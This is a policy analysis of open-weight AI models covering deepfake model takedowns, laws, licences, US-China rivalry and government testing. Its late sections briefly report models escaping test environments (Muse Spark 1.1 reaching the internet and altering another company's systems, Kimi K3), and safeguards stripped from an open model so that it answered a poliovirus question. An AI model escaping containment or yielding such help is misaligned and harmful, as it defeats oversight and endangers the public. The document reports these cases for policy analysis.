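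Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its site but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual sample images. The site was stricter about sexual images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making realistic images of minors.

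### Where the deleted models went

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and a month later it stopped taking credit cards because its payment processor had cut it off, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In May it also banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Tensor.Art restricted similar models in July, also under pressure from payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. Unlike regulators, payment companies could threaten a site's income in every country at once.

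Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which draws on data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. Users had begun copying the models as soon as Civitai hinted at new rules, and they had a short period between the announcement and the deletion. By July, a reporter had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under generic names that hid their purpose. That is about a tenth of the total, but he could find only the copies that the people archiving them had indexed. Hugging Face left some of them up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

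Later studies found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models that their makers advertised for uses the sites' own policies forbid or restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About three-quarters offered sexual content, and an automated classifier labelled 1,105 as sexualising minors. The total also includes models that merely drew copyrighted characters, and it counts every version and copy separately. The original site had banned 12 percent of the models, but an archive site still offered access to them.

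The archive's busiest day was 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules and weeks before it banned models of real people. The first change had little effect on new uploads to Civitai itself, where Wang and colleagues counted 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed a board on the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. Users there shared 1,451 sexual models, nearly all through one archive. The original sites had deleted 63 percent of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Users of such a board probably try harder than most to find deleted models.

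Deleting models of named people also does not protect many victims. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos, and 56 percent depicted someone who was not a celebrity. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, without any model of that person, so a man could still use a general image-editing model on a picture of his colleague if Civitai and Hugging Face deleted every celebrity model.

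### Laws against abusive models and images

Britain, the EU and the United States have each passed a law that affects these models or the images they produce.

| Law | What it forbids | Model files | Duty on hosts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images | Covered | Remove promptly on learning of one | Passed 29 April 2026; still marked as not in force on 25 August |
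| EU, additions to the AI Act | Supplying or using AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Unclear | Act on notices of illegal content, under a separate law | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | Not covered | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Duty on platforms since 19 May 2026 |

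The British offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* carries up to five years in prison. It covers possession, so it applies to private copies that no host can delete. A general image model would not count just because someone could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned to make abuse images would. Hosts do not have to search their files, since they are liable only if they know what a user has stored and fail to remove it promptly. The same Act creates an offence for tools that make intimate images of adults and gives platforms 48 hours to take such images down, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

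The Council and the European Parliament added the EU bans during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission had not proposed them. The bans can apply to providers of general-purpose AI as well as to apps built to undress people in photographs, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

For hosts, much depends on whether the AI Act treats what they host as a system. A model becomes a system only when it has further parts, such as a user interface. A Hugging Face Space that produces intimate images is a system, but a LoRA file on its own may not be. The Act generally does not apply to purely personal use, so national criminal law would have to deal with someone who runs the file at home. An open-source licence is no defence, because the Act's exception for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

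The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, lets people who find a fake intimate image of themselves among the sample images posted with a model require the platform to remove the image, but not the model that generated it.

### Licences with conditions and gated downloads

Some developers try to control use through the model licence. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same restrictions. The makers of Stable Diffusion chose one. By January 2024, such licences covered 24 percent of the 174,163 Hugging Face models that had a licence, up from 1 percent in September 2022, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts sexually explicit uses and requires people to pass on a copy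 of the terms. It also found that licences tend to become looser as people build new models from old ones, even where this may break the original terms.

To enforce a model licence, a developer must first discover the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer. The developer then needs a legal claim. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated training process sets their values. If it does not, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract normally binds only people who accepted its terms.

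Gated downloads give the developer a list of who took the files. The user has to log in, share contact details and accept the licence before downloading, and the developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. But users can give false details, and any user can pass the files on. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

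The conditions also get lost when programmers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the licence details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They found 136,375 projects whose code called one of these models, and compared each project's licences with those of its models.

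By one study's rules, 35.5 percent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the terms of the model's licence. That figure covers all the links, including those from models whose licences impose hardly any conditions. Among models with AI-specific licences, which usually restrict use, only 0.4 percent of the links led to a project that kept a licence of that type. Almost all the rest led to projects under permissive licences such as MIT. For models whose licences forbid commercial use, the share that kept the same type of licence was slightly higher, at 6.7 percent.

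These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. Many programs contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. The result also depends on the rule that software must repeat the model's conditions. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-comparison tool, which lacks rules for AI licences, the share of violations fell from 35.5 percent to 3.2 percent. Choosing a different licence for the software would have resolved 86.4 percent of the conflicts, so developers were more likely careless than defiant. Either way, someone who installs one of these programs may never see the list of forbidden uses.

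### Whether hosts could enforce a ban

A ban on a published model would work much better for very large models than for small ones. If the United States banned Kimi K3 and the courts allowed it, Hugging Face would have to delete the files and American cloud providers would have to stop running the model. But ModelScope could keep the files online in China. The United States could try to block foreign sites, as China does, but people can get round such blocks.

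At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Most people use it on someone else's servers, so the order would cut off most American users within days. A large company with its own copy would probably stop using it to avoid the legal risk. GLM-5.3 would take up about 160 gigabytes, so a well-funded criminal group could run it on its own hardware. A LoRA file is often no more than a few hundred megabytes and runs on a gaming computer, and users can share it in a chat.

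Advance notice makes a ban less effective because users can copy models before they are deleted, as Civitai's users began to do. But a government usually has to give companies notice and a chance to object, and it may have to defend the ban in court while downloads continue.

Hosts could catch more copies that reappear by comparing a digital fingerprint of each new file with those of models that other sites have deleted, though this finds only exact copies. Closing accounts may work better, because relatively few people do most of the uploading. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which came from 424 accounts. On Civitai, a single user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Hugging Face does not seem to have closed accounts consistently. It removed some or all of the content of the users whom Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools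 targeting a former Trump cabinet official* had identified in an earlier investigation, but most of them still appeared to have accounts.

The value of removing models from hosting sites depends on who causes the harm. A gang that wants GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks will look for another copy, so deleting the model from the main sites would mostly inconvenience other users. Many people who make sexual images of a colleague or former partner have no technical skill and will use whatever tool is easiest to find. Removing the easy tools could prevent a good deal of that abuse, even if copies of every deleted file survive elsewhere.

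## How rivalry between states shapes the choice of rules

A government can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but not a rival's. If Amazon took Ergo off Hugging Face, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. Officials in Washington and Beijing therefore base their rules partly on what they expect the other government to allow. Countries that train no leading models depend on the weights that US and Chinese companies publish.

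### A decision for two states

A small invented example shows the incentives. The numbers are only an illustration and do not measure anything.

Two states, A and B, each have a laboratory with a strong new model, and each must decide whether to let its laboratory publish the weights. Companies around the world build on free models. Their adoption is worth 4 units to the state whose model they use, through trade, influence and a say in technical standards. If both states publish, they share the users and get 2 each. Criminals use free models too, and once any strong model is public, misuse does each state 3 units of harm. A second release adds no harm, because a criminal needs only one model.

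| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets -3, B gets 1 |
| A publishes | A gets 1, B gets -3 | A gets -1, B gets -1 |

If state B publishes its model, state A suffers the misuse even if it withholds its own. A's payoff is then -3 if it withholds and -1 if it publishes and takes half the users. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and 1 by publishing. A therefore does better by publishing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both publish and get -1, although both would get 0 if neither published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

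If the harm from misuse rises to 5, a state that publishes alone gets 4 minus 5, or -1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both withhold. Neither state then has a reason to publish if it expects the other to withhold. But if B publishes, A does better by publishing too, getting -3 instead of -5. With these numbers, A should withhold only if it thinks the chance that B will withhold is better than two in three. If the harm were 10, a chance better than one in four would be enough.

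In general, a state does best to match the other's restraint only if the harm from misuse exceeds the whole value of adoption. If the harm is less than half that value, both states are better off when both publish than when neither does, so they have no reason to negotiate. If the harm were 1, for example, each would gain 1. The dilemma arises between these limits, where each state publishes although both would be better off if neither did.

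The example leaves out that companies usually make the decision, for commercial reasons, and that a state only allows or prevents it. Its assumption that a second release adds no harm also fails when the second model is much stronger than the first. If Anthropic released the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, attackers would gain abilities that no Chinese open model offers.

Misuse may harm the two states by different amounts. If the harm were 5 for A and only 3 for B, B would publish its model weights regardless of what A did, and A would then publish as well. Restraint would therefore depend on the state that misuse harms less. A third country with a strong laboratory would make restraint harder, since it could take all the users while the other two held back.

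Real states also choose again every few months whether to publish a model's weights, which makes restraint easier. If one breaks an understanding not to publish, the other can respond by publishing its next model. A breach is easy to notice because anyone can download the model. But neither side can undo the first breach, because published weights cannot be taken back.

### American support for open models

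The Trump administration argued in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that open models have geostrategic value because businesses and researchers worldwide could adopt them as standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models and proposed to help them, partly by giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary review of new models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

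In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, officials turned their attention to the Chinese models that American companies were already using. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July asking him not to ban the models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few large American providers.

Two days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a leading closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, and Amazon did so later. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text.

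The signatories conceded that open weights have "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model or easily trace its modified versions. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that its developer might miss. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. The letter does not mention China, but the signatories' fear of losing users to another country is evident throughout.

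Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run open models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund start-ups that cannot afford closed models. OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, because they earn most of their AI income from closed models, though both publish smaller open ones.

Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argues that publishing weights makes no difference to that danger, because the worst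 model might be one that a laboratory secretly trains for the Chinese army.

Amodei also fears misuse, and thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He wants tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

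Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The best example in support of the letter's claim is the Hugging Face break-in, in which an open model helped the defenders. The two examples are compatible, because a defender can patch software much faster than a government can vaccinate a population. In the invented example, Amodei would put the harm from misuse higher than the signatories would, at least for biology.

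Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models and free Chinese models hold its prices down. Limits on chips and distillation would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors. But Amodei's argument against banning American use of Chinese models is more credible because a ban would have protected his company's sales most directly.

Congress has so far tried to promote American open models and publicize how foreign ones compare. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Republican from Colorado, announced on 1 September that a House subcommittee had approved his Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models and to develop policies to help them compete. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks to data, supply chains and national security, and publish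 comparisons with American ones. Evans's summary mentions neither subsidies for developers nor limits on foreign models. The bill does not appear to have become law.

*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in China's state-run Global Times, treated the bill as proof of a double standard, objecting that Washington wanted to promote its own open models while regularly publicising the dangers of everyone else's. The criticism is fair as a description, but a published comparison is a mild tool, and it could embarrass American developers if their models turned out to be worse or more expensive.

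### Why American developers publish less

Government support has not given the United States the best open models, partly because American companies can earn more from closed ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage companies from investing in better models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models.

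Ball may be right about a company that sells access to its best model, since a free rival of similar quality limits what the company can charge. But Nvidia gains whenever more people run models on its chips, so it can afford to support free models. A country whose chipmakers and cloud providers profit from open models may therefore gain overall while its closed developers lose.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, offers another explanation in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. It argues that American companies publish open models irregularly, so developers cannot plan around the next one. Leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

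The laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes that, in return, each laboratory be required to publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them. The institute concedes that few models are both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The plan also depends on the laboratories valuing the exemption more than the income they would lose, which may not be true of companies that earn billions from closed models.

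Cost is a large part of the problem. Two House committees reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, all said they compared performance, cost, speed and flexibility when choosing models. Online access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as access to Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praises the committees' proposal to build an American alternative but finds their account of the specific risks of Chinese models vague. He notes that they warn of dangers ordinary security tests might miss, and that any AI system could have such dangers.

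### Why China lets its companies publish

Chinese developers publish their weights partly because they have less computing power than their American rivals. When a laboratory publishes its weights, outside developers improve the model at their own expense. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts put in under $40 billion.

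Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware and software to a leading model without waiting for its developer. Liang estimates that Huawei needs four chips to match one from Nvidia. The United States can restrict sales of Nvidia's chips, but it cannot stop programmers from improving software for Huawei's.

The companies also have commercial motives. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said his company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its managers' minds. He thinks American customers would not trust an online service from a Chinese company, so Z.ai has to publish weights to enter the American market. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells some of the strongest only as a service. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted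 to publish everything while its managers cared more about income.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five reinforcing reasons, including national prestige and a wish to undermine the income of American laboratories. That wish is hard to separate from ordinary competition, because a newcomer that cuts its prices also reduces its rivals' income. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) describes a Chinese approach to general AI that prioritizes manufacturing productivity and industry-specific models. Open weights also suit that aim, since a factory can adapt them to its own machines.

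The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open weights, which give its agencies, banks and armed forces the same privacy and independence as other users, including for work on secret data. Misuse may also do less harm to the Chinese government than to America's, if Webster is right that China's controls on online platforms would contain political uses of a model. In the invented example, a state in that position publishes weights even when its rival would prefer a truce.

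### What Xi promised

In July, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Many readers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights, but Xi also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Xi's support for open source as unconditional, which overlooks the second half of his speech. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is more cautious. He notes in *AI Under Heaven* that Chinese state media have also used "open source" for chip architecture, and he thinks the term is vague enough for the government to stop the publication of the most advanced models without breaking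 a promise. The Canadian think tank CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* adds that neither Xi's address nor the announcement of China's new AI organisation explicitly committed China to open models. It still expects China to stay with them for now.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, has the stated aim of closing the gap in AI between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to finance projects such as roads and power stations. Unlike the bank's borrowers, who need approval for each loan, WAICO's members can already download open-weight models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the organisation as part of an attempt to set the rules for AI as well as supply it.

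Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, says openly that he expects countries that take Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules along with them. He considers this more persuasive than exporting rules alone. There is little evidence so far that adopting the models has this effect. A country that downloads Qwen does not have to adopt any Chinese law, and Perplexity's retrained version of R1 shows that users can remove political restrictions they dislike.

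China's position could change as its models become more dangerous. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thinks Beijing may decide that its strongest models are too dangerous to release, as Washington did with some closed models (Shen 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). Officials could use the licences drafted in October to block such releases, but the draft provides for automatic approval of open releases. Beijing seems to think the value of adoption outweighs the harm, at least for current models.

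### Countries that build on other countries' models

Few countries can afford to train a leading model from scratch. Most of those that want a national model take a foreign open one and train it further on their own language and data. In August, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index (2026) found that most national model projects that disclose their starting point are fine-tuned versions of foreign open weights. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, and France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second.

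Chinese weights have nonetheless entered countries that are wary of China. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model and received some money from the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another Japanese company, Abeja, used government money to build a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, is also based on Qwen. The Rakuten case suggests that any count based on developers' disclosures may be incomplete, since a developer may not advertise that its national model is partly Chinese.

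Countries without a leading AI developer get cheap models and suffer the misuse, but they get little of the prestige or trade that a leading developer gains from adoption. A government in this position will favour open release if free use is worth more to it than the harm, though it has no say in either. It also depends on new versions. Rakuten can run DeepSeek V3 for as long as it likes, but the model will fall further behind if nobody replaces it.

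The June order against Anthropic made many governments more nervous about American closed models. The Daily Sabah opinion article *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) argues that Türkiye cannot base defence, health care or finance on access that another country can cut off overnight. It recommends running open models on Turkish machines, but warns that doing so safely takes hardware and skilled staff. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open models to American closed ones, at least on the margin.

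The European Union wants to depend on neither the United States nor China. It has an open-weight developer in Mistral, which Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes as the closest thing to a leading open laboratory outside those two countries. Six national projects in the CNAS index, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, build wholly or partly on Mistral's models. The most recent of the six dates from February 2025, so Mistral does not seem to have gained much from Europe's growing interest in technological independence.

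Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese technology that combines open models with hardware from several suppliers. It would work only if a group of middle powers agreed on common standards for buying AI, to form a large enough customer. The EU's rules and its policy on technological independence follow similar reasoning. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

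This aim can conflict with the EU's safety rules. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from the European market, most of the companies that lost a cheap supplier would be European. A regulator whose companies depend on foreign models has a reason to enforce its rules leniently, at least until a European developer offers something comparable.

Both rivals could also stop publishing their best models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, examines what that would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it uses. Meta has kept its Muse Spark model closed, and Llama may lose its popularity with national projects if no newer versions appear. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and China's draft rules would require licences for the largest future models. Countries that depend on American or Chinese models can protect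 themselves a little by keeping copies of current versions and building systems that work with more than one model, but neither measure would give them the next generation.

### Do restrictions send users to a rival?

Opponents of limits on American open models often argue that restrictions would only move users to Chinese ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* sets out the full argument. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train their own leading models, and many cannot afford to rely on closed ones, so they will build on whatever is open. Stopping American developers from publishing open models would not slow Chinese progress, and the country whose models others build on would gain the income and the influence over standards.

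The argument is convincing for a model such as Ergo, which a Chinese open model already outscores. But it is weak for one as far ahead as Claude Fable 5.2, because users would have no equally good Chinese model to switch to. Restricting publication of such a model would give defenders some time, perhaps three months based on recent measurements, or perhaps longer.

The argument also depends on China continuing to publish its models. If Beijing held back its strongest models, American developers could hold back theirs without losing users to China. Governments that repeat the argument to each other can therefore end up like the two states in the example, each publishing because the other does.

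Another objection is that adoption may be worth less than its supporters think. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, because the supplier gives away the weights, sells products around them and profits from the dependence. But downloaded weights run without their developer, whereas a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer. China's influence over Rakuten would come from the next version, or from cloud services and chips if Rakuten also bought those. If officials overestimate the value of adoption, they will also overestimate what their country would lose by restricting releases.

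Supporters of limits on Chinese models have their own displacement argument. CNAS (2026) published an August article arguing that the spread of Chinese models among American companies is driving out American open developers. It also cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. On this view, a restriction at home would move American users to American models and give the developers of those models the income to improve them.

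Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) draws a comparison with electric cars. High American tariffs keep Chinese cars out, and Brookings says the result has been higher prices and less innovation in the United States while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. The comparison helps show that protected companies have less reason to improve. It fits revenue less well, because a Chinese carmaker earns money on every car it sells abroad, whereas Z.ai earns nothing when someone downloads GLM-5.3.

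Neither side has good evidence of what a ban would do, because no large country has banned private companies from using the leading Chinese open models. Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models mainly for cost and flexibility, so a ban would probably raise their costs unless an American open model were nearly as cheap. Some companies would move to Ergo and others to closed models, and the ban would help American open developers only to the extent that companies chose Ergo. It would not affect users in Jakarta or Lagos.

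### The talks agreed in September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), agreed to hold talks on AI. The two governments also planned a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Open weights do not appear to be on the agenda. On the first day of the summit, Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that what Washington should do about open models had received surprisingly little attention, even though most of the capable ones were Chinese.

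An agreement on open weights would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because each government could see what the other's companies had published, but it would be harder to negotiate. The United States would be asking China to give up a strategy that compensates for its shortage of chips while continuing to restrict those chips. China would probably want something in return, and if it asked for easier access to computing power, the American laboratories that complain about distillation would object.

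A deal limited to biological weapons has better prospects than a broader one. Amodei thinks that safety testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He believes this may be possible for biological weapons because a pandemic would also harm China. Biology is the clearest case in which the harm could exceed anything a state gains from the adoption of open models. The US and Chinese governments could start by agreeing on which biological abilities an open-weight model must not have, and each could test its own companies' models.

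## Whether voluntary commitments and guidance change what developers do

For now, governments can usually only ask developers to withhold dangerous weights. Since 2023, they have sought public commitments, issued technical guidance and offered to test models before release, none of which carries a legal penalty of its own. It is hard to tell whether these efforts change developers' behavior, because companies tend to promise what they already planned to do.

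### Promises and guidance since 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, sharing what they learned with one another and with governments, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

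The promises covered fewer open models than the list of signatories suggests. The July group's promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Meta's open models were weaker at the time, so Meta could publish them without breaking its promises. For the September group, the baseline was each company's own best model.

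At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The 16 included Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), which all publish weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about the results.

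The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, offers technical advice rather than collecting commitments. Its July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models advises developers to predict how an attacker might use a planned model, measure the abilities that would enable that misuse, and release the model only once they have reduced the risk enough. A second draft in January 2025 added advice on cyber and biological risks and recommended assessing marginal risk. Much of this advice suits open-weight developers because it concerns decisions made before release, but the advice on monitoring for misuse afterwards helps them much less.

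### The American review and the models it leaves out

The American government also tests models with their developers' consent. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

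President Trump's order of 2 June created a separate review for cyber risks. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop secret tests and decide how capable a model must be to qualify for review, according to the law firm DWT (2026). A developer may then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Officials finished the framework for the review in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

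At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told leading American laboratories that the US frontier model review would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says American companies' open models are reportedly exempt too.

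The government has not fully explained the exemption in public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Those are better reasons for making the review voluntary than for exempting open models from it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were opposing a different proposal, from officials who wanted export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

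Leaving out Chinese developers also makes practical sense, because they are very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the National Security Agency. But this reason doesn't apply to Amazon, which could submit an open model as easily as OpenAI submits a closed one.

The exemption hinders government testing least when a developer sells access to a model before publishing the weights, because testers can then use the paid service. The British and American institutes reported on Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. If a developer publishes the weights on the day it announces a model, attackers and government testers get it at the same time.

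### MacCarthy's case for including open models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a model's dangers do not depend on whether its developer later publishes the weights. An outside testing company misconfigured a security test, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from tests that the government wants for closed models. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped a testing environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

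A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and received an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can still repair it or block an account.

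A stronger reply is that the American review concerns cyber abilities, which testers can measure with the safeguards off. For an open model, this is more useful than testing with the safeguards on, because it shows what abilities an attacker would have after removing them. The developer could use the result to decide whether to publish the model.

MacCarthy would go beyond testing and ban models that fail. To the objection that copies would still circulate, he replies that governments pass gun laws even though some criminals will still get guns. He points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large American clouds, which the government can reach. This approach works for a model the size of Kimi K3 but much less well for one that fits on a gaming computer. He accepts that foreign hosts are a problem and proposes cooperation with China. He argues that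 if models had to pass the review to be sold in the United States, Washington would have something to offer Beijing in return.

None of this is possible under a voluntary review. MacCarthy calls the current review "voluntary in name only" because officials could respond to a refusal with export controls, which they imposed on Anthropic in June after a dispute over safeguards. That threat is weaker for open-weight developers because the export rules do not cover published weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say over safety reviews.

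### What would show an effect

An audit can show that a company kept a promise without showing that the promise made any difference. To credit a commitment or a piece of guidance with a change, one would need to see that the developers it addressed changed their behaviour after it appeared, that other developers did not change in the same way over the same period, and that no commercial or legal reason explains the change just as well.

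Suppose that after a round of commitments, the share of signatories that publish safety tests rises from 20 to 60 percent, while the share among other developers rises from 10 to 40 percent. Most of the signatories' increase would probably have happened without the commitments. The commitments might explain the remaining 10 points, but so could differences between the companies that chose to sign and those that didn't, and equally well.

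Timing can rule out some explanations for a developer's behavior. A company can write a policy document in a few weeks, but it must decide months before release to remove a subject from a model's training data. If a filtered model appears days after an announcement, the work must have started earlier, though the company may have known about the announcement in advance, especially if officials consulted it.

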